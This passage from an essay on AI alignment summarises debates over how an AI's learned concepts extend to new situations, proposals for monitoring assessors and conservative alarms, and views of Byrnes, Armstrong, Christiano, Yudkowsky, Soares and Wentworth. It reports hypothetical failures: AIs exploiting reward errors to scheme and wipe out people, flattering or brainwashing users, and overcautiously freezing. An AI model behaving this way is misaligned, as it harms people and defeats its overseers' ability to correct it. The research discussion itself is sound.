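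One objection is that chatbots already give sensible answers about whether a science-fiction scenario would count as flourishing. Byrnes answers that these scenarios aren't new to the model, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, whereas the present day would have been new to an ancient Egyptian. A commenter on the essay argued that much of human morality comes from culture rather than instinct, since almost nobody objected to slavery for most of history, even people who saw it daily. If people could learn to object through argument and example, an AI might extend its concepts in the same way. This seems a fair challenge to Byrnes's claim that only something like human instincts can do this, though it doesn't show that the AI's extended concepts would turn out well.

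### What the AI should do at an edge case

Stuart Armstrong makes concept extrapolation central to alignment. In this approach, when a concept no longer clearly applies, the AI works out several candidates for what it should now mean. In an interview with AXRP, Armstrong describes a range of cases. A car painted a new colour is obviously still a car. Physicists gave up the old concept of energy when relativity arrived, but the new one clearly continues it. Morality has successes too, such as the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which the people who wrote those words had not intended. Armstrong argues that no theory can guarantee or rule out a good extrapolation, so researchers need much more practical experience of when it works.

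Byrnes objects that there is no obvious fact for the AI to get right. He asks what "human flourishing" would mean in a future with superintelligent octopuses and people merged with computers.

He is more hopeful about at least noticing that something has gone wrong. He suggests that a fairly simple program could watch for four signs:

- A thought assessor is very uncertain of its own score.
- Different assessors diverge in new and unexpected ways.
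- The AI's estimate of a plan swings between good and bad as its attention moves from one aspect to another.
- The world model settles on a situation it considers very improbable.

The second sign gives engineers a use for the candidates they don't reward. If they reward BENEFIT alone, they can keep COMPLIANCE and THANKS as monitors. Plan B's scores of 0.1, 0.4 and 3.0 would stand out, and a person could investigate. An alarm would have to respond only to unusual patterns, because one that responded to every disagreement would go off whenever someone cleared a path at night. Byrnes would go much further and install some 30,000 assessors, one for each word in the dictionary. Their outputs would go to the programmers and have no effect on reward, so the AI's search for high scores wouldn't involve them, at least directly.

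But detecting an edge case gives the programmers little information about what the AI has found, and none about what it should do. One response is *conservatism*, where the system makes the valence of the current thought negative whenever it detects an edge case, so the AI drops the plan. The AI might then freeze in an emergency, but Byrnes accepts this in a first generation, as long as nobody puts it in charge during emergencies such as a fire on an aeroplane. It could still do useful work, such as designing a safer successor.

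Byrnes worries that almost every interesting plan will set off the alarm. An AI that never does anything is worthless to its developers, so they would turn the caution down until the AI became useful, and nobody knows whether the remaining caution would be enough. His 2025 essay adds a stronger objection. He expects that a safe AI will have to compete with, or prevent, dangerous ones that have no such limits, and he sees no way for it to do so without strategies nobody has tried before.

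The system could also ask people. In the simplest version, the alarm stops the AI and prints out its activations, and programmers work out what it was thinking and assign a value by hand. Asking people works well for an image classifier, because the program can choose the most informative pictures and show them to someone. But an AI's thought may not correspond to any picture, and Byrnes doubts that interpretability tools will be good enough to turn billions of numbers into a question a person can answer.

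People use their whole intelligence to explain unfamiliar ideas to one another, so perhaps the AI should *want* to ask. A helpful person checks what you meant without an alarm to prompt them. An AI with that motive could learn when a question is worth asking and how to phrase it. But Byrnes points out that this version relies on the AI's motives, when the engineers wanted protection in case they had given it the wrong ones. "Ask when unsure" is also a concept with edge cases. The AI still has to decide what to do if its supervisor is drunk, confused or dead, and whether its question was a leading one.

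Paul Christiano has argued that such a motive would correct itself, because an AI that is helpful enough would want to fix its own preferences in directions people would like, so a small initial error would shrink. Byrnes isn't convinced, because the error might affect the AI's idea of what it means for people to want something, and the AI would then use that faulty idea to correct itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is very pessimistic about AI risk, argues that a powerful AI will care mainly about future outcomes, which conflicts with accepting correction. Byrnes rejects that argument too, since an AI could care about both outcomes and how it behaves. Overall, he is uncertain but leans towards pessimism.

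If Christiano were right, a small initial error would matter much less, because an AI that started with a slightly wrong concept of helping could work its way to a better one. Whether it would do so depends on which of the three candidates it started with. An AI with BENEFIT has some reason to find out what is good for people, while one with THANKS has reason to find out only what pleases them.

### How bad a near miss would be

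Byrnes says he doesn't know what kind of future would follow if the engineers reward a concept close to the right one and the AI pursues it without limit. He is cautiously optimistic that there would be no mass torture. He thinks the AI might wipe out humanity or might bring about a rather good future, and he isn't sure how to reduce his uncertainty. In one bad outcome he describes, the AI prevents society from ever changing, because any change would make the world match its concept of "human flourishing" less closely. In another, it replaces people with a modified version of the computer game The Sims. Simulated people might match the concept poorly, but still better than anything the AI could achieve with real people.

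As Byrnes understands it, Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, is at least 90% confident that engineers won't get an AI's goal anywhere close to the one they intended. On that view, the choice between BENEFIT and THANKS hardly matters, because the AI will probably end up with a goal unrelated to either. In 2023 Byrnes, by contrast, thought a developer could probably aim an AI at roughly "human flourishing", and his doubts were mostly about what would happen afterwards.

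John Wentworth, who is more optimistic than Byrnes, proposed a similar plan in 2022 called "Just Retarget the Search", in which engineers find the part of an AI that holds its goal and point it at a concept they prefer. Wentworth expects to find the goal in a single learned structure that also contains the AI's beliefs, while Byrnes expects programmers to build beliefs and desires as separate parts. If Wentworth is right that most learners settle on the same distinct concepts, or "natural abstractions", there should be fewer nearby concepts to choose from, and a concept is more likely to survive further learning. Byrnes replies that a plan to deploy a new technology has to be judged by the world it would create, which might have different natural abstractions from this one.

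Researchers disagree about how obvious a failure would be. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* reports a fair amount of agreement that an AI exploiting errors in its reward would scheme and then wipe people out. There is much less agreement about an AI whose concept extends badly to new situations. Some researchers expect the same catastrophe, while others expect the AI to go wrong gradually, or to produce a future that is good but not nearly as good as it could have been. Byrnes expects blatant failures because he thinks many common moral intuitions rest on confused ideas that won't survive better understanding, but he admits he has no crisp argument for this.

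His preference between his two approaches changed more clearly than his estimate of the danger did. In December 2025, *My AGI safety research* placed this plan and the one modelled on human social instincts on a single spectrum, and he disliked the whole spectrum. At one end, engineers install a desire and then prevent any other from becoming as strong. At the other, they write a reward function and let it keep shaping the AI's desires. His main doubt about the second approach was that human social instincts may work only at human speed and in a society where nobody has overwhelming power.

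By mid-2026 Byrnes clearly favoured the social-instinct approach, though he wasn't happy about it. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* proposes giving the AI two drives. One makes it feel good when it thinks someone is happy, which on its own could lead it to put everyone on a heroin drip. The other makes it feel good when people think well of it, which in humans develops into pride in being honest or considerate. Byrnes hopes this pride would restrain the first drive, and that both drives would keep producing reactions to new situations, as they do in people.

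He no longer favours helpfulness as the goal, however carefully defined. An AI that seeks people's immediate approval will flatter them, and one that seeks their eventual approval will brainwash them. Even an AI that took pride in being helpful in the usual sense would be too agreeable, because few people call it helpful to keep arguing with someone who is badly mistaken. He would rather have an AI that wants to work out the truth and share it, though he expects this to fail too.

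The social-instinct approach still needs a search through the world model. Its drives depend on how other people feel, so the AI's reward function has to recognise the concepts of joy, distress and approval among unlabelled activity. Byrnes leans towards letting the AI watch people until it has formed these concepts, then having engineers find and label them. Concepts of emotions may be easier to find than the concept of helping, because emotions show more directly in faces and voices. But the engineers could mistake the concept of smiling for the concept of happiness, and the labels could go out of date as the AI learns.
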